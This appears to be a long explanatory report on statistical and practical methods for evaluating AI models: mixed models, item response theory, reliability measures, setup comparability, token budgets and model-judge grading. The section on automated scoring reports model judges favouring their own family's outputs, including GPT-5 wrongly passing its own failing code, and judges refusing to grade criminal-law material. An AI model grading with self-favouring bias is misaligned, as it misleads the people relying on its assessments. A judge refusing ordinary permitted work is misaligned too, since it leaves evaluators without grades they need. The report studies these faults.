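*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, is built around the distinction between *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the potential items like them. The best estimate of both may be 80%, but generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because it includes data noise, the variation that comes from which items were sampled. A difference between two models can therefore be reliable on the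 benchmark's own items but not on the wider class of items they represent.

To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that other sciences use widely and AI evaluators rarely do. A simple version works as follows:

1. Each language model has some chance, p, of solving each item.
2. The method converts this chance into log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], because a chance has to stay between 0 and 1 while log-odds can take any value. A chance of 80% becomes 1.39.
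3. It sets the log-odds equal to the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance on an item of average difficulty (0), 60% on an item of difficulty 1, and 92% on one of difficulty −1.
4. Each model's ability is a separate unknown number, or fixed effect. Item difficulties are random effects, which means that the method treats them as draws from a bell curve. The word "mixed" refers to this combination.
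5. Software finds the abilities and the width of the bell curve that best fit all the marks of all the models.
6. Averaging a model's chance over the whole bell curve gives its generalized accuracy. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the model in this example gets about 77%. This is below its 80% on an average item because it loses more on hard items than it gains on easy ones.

Keller and colleagues tried GLMMs on simulated data and on 22 leading language models' results from three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual questions of Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the methods gave similar accuracies on GPQA Diamond but quite different intervals. The usual formula made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide because it treats the items as a random sample, when they are in fact fixed.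 For generalized accuracy, the formula was valid but gave the widest intervals. Averaging several trials per item narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as that item difficulties follow a bell curve. A batch of items with wrong answer keys could break that assumption by creating a cluster of impossible items. Evaluators can check for this because a GLMM also estimates each item's difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or the labels are inaccurate.

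A GLMM can also show whether an evaluator should add more questions or run more trials. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Adding questions would be the better way to make that score more precise, while extra trials would help more with "Formal Fallacies".

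Even when intervals are narrow, some comparisons between models remain uncertain. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a generalized linear mixed model to compare models' yes-or-no answers about 200 research papers, with the papers as random effects. It found no evidence that four of the models differed from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this doesn't show that they are equally good.

### Shorter tests through item response theory

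If evaluators know how hard each item is, they can skip the ones that would tell them little. This is the idea behind item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people. Its two-parameter version adds one number per item to the equation above:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability around that difficulty. The information that an item provides about θ is a² × P × (1 − P). The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For a model with an ability of 1:

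| Item | a | b | Chance of success | Information | Items needed for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far too easy | 1 | −3 | 98% | 0.018 | About 900 |
| Well matched | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 64 |
| Well matched and sharp | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 16 |

Sixteen well-chosen items can thus measure a model's ability as precisely as 900 easy ones. To choose such items, evaluators first estimate a and b for every item from the results of models that have already taken the test. They can then pick a fixed short test or use adaptive testing, in which a program repeatedly chooses the most informative item for its current estimate of the model's ability and updates the estimate after each answer.

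In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built an adaptive test from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. They used it to follow six other models through training, when developers test the same model dozens of times. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU, the adaptive test predicted results on a related benchmark better than a random sample did, and its scores fluctuated less between training steps, with one-fiftieth of the items. Compared with a rival method that used 143 items per benchmark, it predicted results about as accurately (an average error of 8.6 ranks, against 8.7), but its scores fluctuated only about a third as much.

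Item response theory may also help with saturation. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that ranking models by estimated ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by safety score, with correlations of 0.97 to 1.00, and still separated models that all scored above 95%. Both rankings came from the same answers, so the high correlations are unsurprising, and they don't confirm that the finer distinctions near the top are real.

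These savings depend on good estimates of a and b, which need many test-takers. A school exam may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, but AI benchmarks tend to have thousands of questions and few models. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites work showing that estimates for items are poor when only 30 models have taken the test. It also describes a study of shortened agent benchmarks in which changing the scaffold preserved the rankings but made the estimated scores unreliable.

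Scores are harder to estimate for new models that are stronger than any in the calibration data, and these are the models buyers and regulators care about most. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) simulated this case by fitting shortened tests on weaker models and applying them to the top 30%. With a tenth of the items, a plain random sample beat all but one of the more elaborate methods, and its results overlapped with that method's. The elaborate methods had learned patterns from the weaker models that did not hold for the stronger ones.

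Any single random sample of test items may be unrepresentative. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that random samples often shorten a benchmark well, but that the results vary from sample to sample. If a model scores 80% on a 500-item benchmark, for example, a random 100 of those items will estimate that score with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. This error is sizeable, but the evaluator can calculate it in advance. Adaptive testing looks like the better choice for a developer tracking similar models, while a random sample is safer for a newly released frontier model.

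Wang is more sceptical of the whole approach, because a few questions can't give a reliable signal, however carefully chosen, when a model's answers to the same question vary a lot. There is also disagreement about what the result means. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. Someone who wants to know how many jobs out of 100 a system will complete needs its accuracy rather than an ability estimate.

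### Success on average and success every time

An average score can be precise without showing how dependable a system is. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent trial succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ = 0.43). Another agent with the same average might always succeed on 90% of its tasks and always fail on the rest. It would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of its tasks, and its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

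Evaluators separate these cases with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If an agent solved a task in c of m trials, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to pick k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all m. With 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 5, the estimate is 56/252, or 22%.

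Real agents fall between the two extremes. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the DeepSWE-preview agent averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^5 would have been only 0.5%. Most of its repeated successes therefore came from a group of tasks that it solved fairly dependably.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures more than repeated success, proposing twelve measures under four headings. *Consistency* covers whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task. *Robustness* compares its ordinary accuracy with its accuracy when tools are faulty, data formats change or instructions are reworded. *Predictability* compares its stated confidence with its results. *Safety* covers how often it breaks rules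 and how much harm that does. The overall score averages the first three and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, the measure is separate from accuracy. Five runs make it rather coarse. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 instead of 0, because the runs on some tasks would agree by chance.

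Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after discarding 24 with known errors. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, and it lagged behind accuracy. Most agents coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately on average, although on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

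The result suggests that reliability should not be inferred from accuracy, but it comes from only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. At 80% accuracy, 26 tasks give a standard error of up to 7.8 points, so small differences between models on τ-bench are weak evidence that one model is better. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on an earlier version of the study, urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of automated evaluation.

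Reliability can be a problem even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of easy questions that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The main measure, family pass^4, requires consistent success across both repeated runs and variants.

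The top five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18, requiring consistent success instead of a single success lowered scores by 7.6 to 80.1 points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. With 136 families, the winner's score has a standard error of up to 2.3 points, so confirming a narrow lead would require a paired test.

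The exam's designers selected questions that models had failed, so its scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Those five models came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the selection may also have made the exam harder for those companies' models than for others.

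## Comparability: when two scores can be set side by side

A paired test can show that one model's lead over another is too large to be chance, but not whether the lead comes from the models or from differences in how the evaluator ran them. If the two scores come from different evaluators, some difference in setup is likely.

### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, the company Hugging Face ran a public leaderboard of open models. Users noticed that the model at the top, LLaMA-65B, scored much lower there on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, than in its own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the code. Three programs for running MMLU were in use, with the same questions and almost the same prompt, but they read off the model's answer differently:

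- The original code, by MMLU's designers, compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest.
- HELM let the model write its answer and accepted only the correct letter.
- The LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the four full answers, each with its letter and text.

| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
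|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code but trails it by 3.9 with the harness. The harness wasn't simply stricter, since GPT-NeoX-20B scored about 7 points higher with it. That model did little better than chance when it had to pick a letter, but apparently it could still distinguish more plausible-sounding answers from less plausible ones. The harness's developers later changed their code to match the original.

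### What can differ between two runs

Prompt wording now matters less on simple tests. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread no wider than chance variation would produce on 198 questions.

Agents' scores are more sensitive to setup. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. The effect is largest for weaker models, and the strongest models now score so high on this benchmark that a better scaffold can add little. By September 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results all scored above 96% with the same simple scaffold.

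The company that serves the model also affects the score. Many providers may offer the same open model, and Epoch AI found that some cut responses short or set lower length limits than they advertised. In one case, the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason before answering never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels. Providers made more of these errors with newer models, which evaluators are in a hurry to test. The programming interface can also affect the score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

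The computing resources available to an agent can affect its score, and this is easy to miss. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes six runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that differed only in the agent's memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, the system shut down any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even for a moment. Removing the limits raised the score by 6 points.

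Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that would otherwise have failed. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of software libraries, which uses up the memory when limits are tight. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The same memory limit can therefore give one model an advantage over another. Anthropic advises treating leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks with scepticism until the setups are known to match.

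Scores from a single evaluator can also stop being comparable. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI made major upgrades to its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, after which scores rose significantly. It re-tested key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 items because they don't run reliably on its machines. This probably matters little, since leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

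### Which parts of the setup have to match

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator judges them. The evaluator should always use the same criteria and graders, but whether to use the same prompts and settings depends on the aim. An evaluator has to hold a prompt constant to test whether it suits one model better than another, but may need to adapt it to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about that model's abilities.

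MedCalc-Bench, on which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical value, is a good test of this distinction. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, compared HELM's usual prompt, which doesn't ask for any working, with one that asks the model to reason step by step:

| Prompt | OpenAI's o3 Mini | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
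|---|---|---|
| HELM's usual prompt | 34.0% | 21.0% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 34.2% | 35.3% |

o3 Mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering whether or not the prompt asks it to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without its reasoning mode, so the usual prompt left it to answer more or less straight away. Most of the 13-point gap came from this. With margins of error of about 3 points on each score, the step-by-step results are a tie.

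Both rows compare the models on identical prompts, so identical prompts are not enough to make a comparison fair. The upper row is still the right one for a buyer whose software needs immediate answers from Claude, but it is a poor guide to which model is better at medical calculation.

The Network's rule is harder to apply to AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks whose instructions tell agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because of uncertainty about whether it was enough. The instruction puts a cautious model at a disadvantage if the benchmark is meant to measure only research skill. But if the benchmark is also meant to measure whether an agent holds back when it should, rewording the instruction for Claude would remove part of the test. The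 evaluator therefore has to define what the benchmark is meant to measure before applying the rule.

The same choice arises with scaffolds. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes tests in which the center ran every model in the same scaffold rather than in its developer's own. But a shared scaffold may suit some models better than others. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so choosing either scaffold would have favoured one company.

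Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. Its own standard scaffold includes file-editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's styles to try to reduce bias.

### Elicitation and the items held back for it

When an evaluator adapts the setup to each model, the comparison depends on how well they do it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the main methods. Evaluators can prompt a model to break a task into parts, give it tools, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or set up several copies to criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

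Tuning can also inflate a score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same items, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and reports the best result. If chance moves each prompt's score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest of the 20 scores will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, or about 75.6%. On new items, the winning prompt would score about 70%.

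An evaluator can inflate a model's score by choosing the prompt that happens to score highest. Reading the model's failures and adding a hint for each one also inflates the score, because the prompt then contains some of the answers.

The remedy is to tune on some items and report results on others. As a starting point, the International Network suggests three sets with no items in common:

- an *exploratory set* of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things out by hand
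- a *tuning set* of 70 to 80% of the items, for adjusting prompts and settings
- an *evaluation set* of 20 to 30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. On a small benchmark, the split makes scores less precise. A fifth of GPQA Diamond is about 40 questions, and a score of 80% on 40 questions has a standard error of 6.3 points, compared with 2.8 on the full set. An evaluator could avoid this loss by tuning on similar questions from elsewhere, if they can be found.

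Evaluators also have to decide what to do about failures that appear only in the final run. METR (2024) says they may fix spurious failures at that point, but not real ones. Evaluators should try in good faith to reduce real failures during tuning, but must count any that remain against the model.

Aali and colleagues followed most of this advice. Their software tuned its prompts on training data, without using the test items. But they used the test scores to identify the best of their five prompting methods, which slightly favours models whose scores happened to vary more. The ranking changed on five of seven benchmarks when each model was given its best prompt. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.8 points behind o3 Mini to 2.2 points ahead, though both gaps are within the margins of error.

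Another risk is unequal effort, which splitting the items does not prevent. A team that knows its own model well may spend weeks on prompts for that model and an afternoon on prompts for a competitor's. The Network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and why they kept or dropped it, which would at least let readers see the imbalance.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to compare many agents under one setup. They chose nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Only two of the benchmarks had previously been used to test four or more of the study's nine models with the same scaffold. The team's harness accepts any scaffold that fits a simple interface, records every call to the model and tracks the cost. Using it, they could vary the model, the scaffold and the benchmark separately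 over 21,730 attempts.

Scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark usually outperform a general-purpose one. They did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Accuracy and cost were only loosely related. On the web-browsing tasks, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and scored about 2 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, which cost $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on these tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000, compared with the $40,000 they spent on everything else.

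In the paper's most surprising result, raising reasoning effort didn't improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would come out this way by chance, so the result is better evidence that the gains were inconsistent than that reasoning did harm. The test was also fairly mild, since high effort for Anthropic's models meant a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens.

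By 2026, the leaderboard had grown to 26,597 attempts, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted the paper. Kapoor and colleagues have since stopped adding new models so they can focus on measuring reliability.

Kapoor and colleagues have declared CORE-Bench solved, after a result that shows the weakness of a fixed setup. The best score with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, was 51.1%, by Claude Opus 4.1. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code, and 95.5% after people corrected grading errors. Some of the increase is due to the newer model, but they report that Opus 4.5 itself did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. Running every model in CORE-Agent kept the setup the same but made the benchmark look much harder than it was.

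### How the spending limit changes the score

An agent that runs out of budget fails the task, even if it was close to a solution. Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, and AISI has tested how much the choice of budget matters.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI with the security company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

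The gains differ greatly between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same scaffold and much larger budgets than usual. Where usual budgets vary, the table starts from the largest:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
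| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems, and it varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget instead starts at 1 million tokens and rises to 10 million. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a budget hundreds of times larger still made almost no difference.

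Part of the improvement comes from letting models answer more than once. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 when it learned whether each answer was right. Someone who needs the answer to an exam question can't give that feedback, and wouldn't know which submission to believe. In the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last submission counted. Counting any correct submission is more realistic for hacking, where an attacker finds out immediately whether an attack has worked.

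Token budgets also affect estimates of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure warrants caution because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, which AISI says takes 12 hours.

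Even so, AISI has kept the 2.5-million limit for its regular trend so that results stay comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A low limit is thus useful for following a trend on a fixed set of tasks, but a poor basis for judging how dangerous a model could be when used by someone willing to spend more.

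McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve over a range of budgets, and comparing models at the same budget. If a curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score underestimates what the model can do. A flat curve can have different causes. On a simulated attack on a company network, the curves of two of the five models they examined levelled off. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed unable to get further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

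Such curves are expensive. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at 50 million tokens. At that price, testing ten models five times each on 71 tasks, the number in the McFadyen study's hacking test, would cost about $35,500, nearly as much as the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

Equal budgets can also be defined in different ways. Kapoor and colleagues looked for the models with the best accuracy for a given budget. Claude Opus 4.1 was among them on three of eight benchmarks when the budget was counted in tokens, but on only one when it was counted in dollars. Dollars matter more to a buyer, but prices change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Token limits aren't standard either. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, whereas Epoch AI sets separate limits of 2 million tokens for new text and 20 million for text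 the model rereads from a cache. Publishing the token counts by type, along with the prices on the day of the test, would let readers compare models by tokens or by dollars.

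## Automated scoring: when grades given by a model can be trusted

Matching prompts, scaffolds and budgets makes two scores comparable only if the marks behind them are right. In a large evaluation, most marks come from one of three methods:

| Method | What it can score | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | A letter, a number or another short answer with one correct value | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form |
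| Program tests | Code, files and databases, which a program can run or inspect | Pass faulty work that the tests don't cover, or reject sound work that their author didn't foresee |
| Model judge | Essays, advice, legal arguments and other free text | Applies criteria inconsistently, or favours a response for an irrelevant reason such as its length |

Exact matching and program tests follow fixed rules, so anyone with the code can see why a response got its mark. The marks can still be badly wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

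A model judge can grade responses that nobody could write such rules for, but sometimes it doesn't return a usable grade. Judges in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) refused to score some material because it touched on criminal law. Ayyagari (2026) reports in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that when a pilot let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer in free text, software couldn't read about 24% of its verdicts.

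The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to consider how complex the responses are when choosing between model judges and rule-based grading. Rules are usually better for grading a whole number or a database entry.

### How a rubric-based judge works

A judge can compare two responses and pick the better one, give a single response an overall mark, or check it against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. HealthBench, the benchmark of medical conversations, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges that work as follows:

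1. Software gives the judge the conversation, including the reply under test, and one criterion.
2. The judge returns "true" if the reply meets every part of the criterion and "false" if it doesn't, in a format that a program can read.
3. The software repeats this for each criterion.
4. On HealthBench, the software then combines the results using a weight for each criterion. The judge never sees the weights, and some criteria count against the reply because they describe faults.

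Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and takes away 5 for recommending a drug. A reply that tells the user to call an ambulance but also recommends a drug earns 5 of the 15 available points, or 33%. If the judge overlooks the drug recommendation, the score doubles to 67%.

Splitting the grade into small decisions lets a doctor dispute one of them without regrading the whole reply. It also seems to make the grades more accurate. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, concludes that a rubric written for the specific task does the most to bring automatic grades closer to human ones.

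Clarifying a rubric can make model judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found this when it tested a way of clarifying rubrics without using any human grades. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

### Agreement with experts

Researchers often measure agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several model judges graded responses to 101 tasks. Average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. In *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, the model judge had a kappa of 0.589 with three legal experts and agreed with them on 79% of individual criteria.

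So a good judge can agree with an expert about as often as another expert does. It may still be a worse grader, because what matters for an average score is whether the errors cancel out. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

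The model judge agreed with human graders on 88.3% of the answers, but its score was about 10 points too low. It accepted 62.1% of the answers, while people accepted 72.0%. In nearly all its errors, the judge failed an answer that people had accepted, often one that was accurate but not very specific.

Human grades are also an imperfect standard. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. The judge's average was almost identical to theirs. However, when compared with the single expert who set the reference grades, one judge, GPT-5.4 mini, was good enough to replace a human reviewer on solutions written by people but not on those written by models. Evaluations grade model-written responses, so evaluators have to validate a judge on those.

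### Position, length and family

A judge that compares two responses should pick the same one whichever comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. Reversing the order changed the judges' choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

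*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a switch rate of 55.4% across four judges. A judge that ignored the order and guessed would switch half the time, so a rate above 50% means the order is influencing the choice.

The direction of position bias varies. Judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, favoured the first response on average. Those tested by Zarei and colleagues mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second response, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no bias.

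The usual remedy for order bias is to run each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This cancels the bias but discards any real preference the judge had in those pairs. Zarei and colleagues reduced the inconsistency between orders by 44 to 65% by letting judges call two summaries equal and having them assess each criterion before deciding. A rubric avoids order bias because the judge sees one response at a time.

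Length is harder to separate from quality. In the same study, the longer of two first drafts won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The share fell to 57% when every summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article. Some of the preference for longer drafts may have been justified, since a longer summary can include more. *PRIMEAPE* tests this more cleanly with pairs that people had rated as equally good. When a judge still picked a winner, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time.

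A judge may also favour responses from its own model family. This bias is hard to measure because the family's responses may actually be better. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families of open models compare responses from all four. The judge from Alibaba's Qwen family supported Qwen's responses far more than the other families' responses, but a fair judge would have done the same, because Qwen's were the strongest. The researchers therefore compared how different judges treated the same responses. Qwen's responses got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a gap of 7.6 points. The gap was positive for all four families, from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

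Familiarity may explain part of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word fragment, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. However, this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause.

Models still favor their own output when the grading criteria are objective. Pombal and colleagues asked models to judge whether code would pass tests whose results were already known. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. The ratio is high partly because GPT-5 made few errors overall, and 97% of its verdicts were correct. On HealthBench, it gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency.

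Other studies found no such pattern, or the opposite one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own responses, 9 marked them down and 3 were close to neutral. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong self-preference among its three judges. The bias therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task, so an evaluator can't assume its size or direction.

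Hiding which model wrote a response does little to reduce a judge's bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8% of the bias. Panels of judges from different developers reduce bias more, but Pombal and colleagues found that some remained.

### Correcting a judge with human grades

An evaluator can get an unbiased score from a biased judge model by having people grade a random sample of the responses, measuring the judge's average error on that sample, and subtracting that error from the judge's overall score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023, and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to rankings.

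Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 responses, and people also grade a random 400 of them. On those 400, the judge wrongly passes 32 responses (8%) and wrongly fails 8 (2%). Its pass rate is therefore 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 6 = 64%.

The standard error has two parts, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives. One comes from the limited number of responses that the judge graded, and the other from estimating its bias on only 400:

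- variance from the judge's marks = 0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 = 0.000021
- variance from the correction = (0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06²) / 400 = 0.000241
- standard error = √(0.000021 + 0.000241) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

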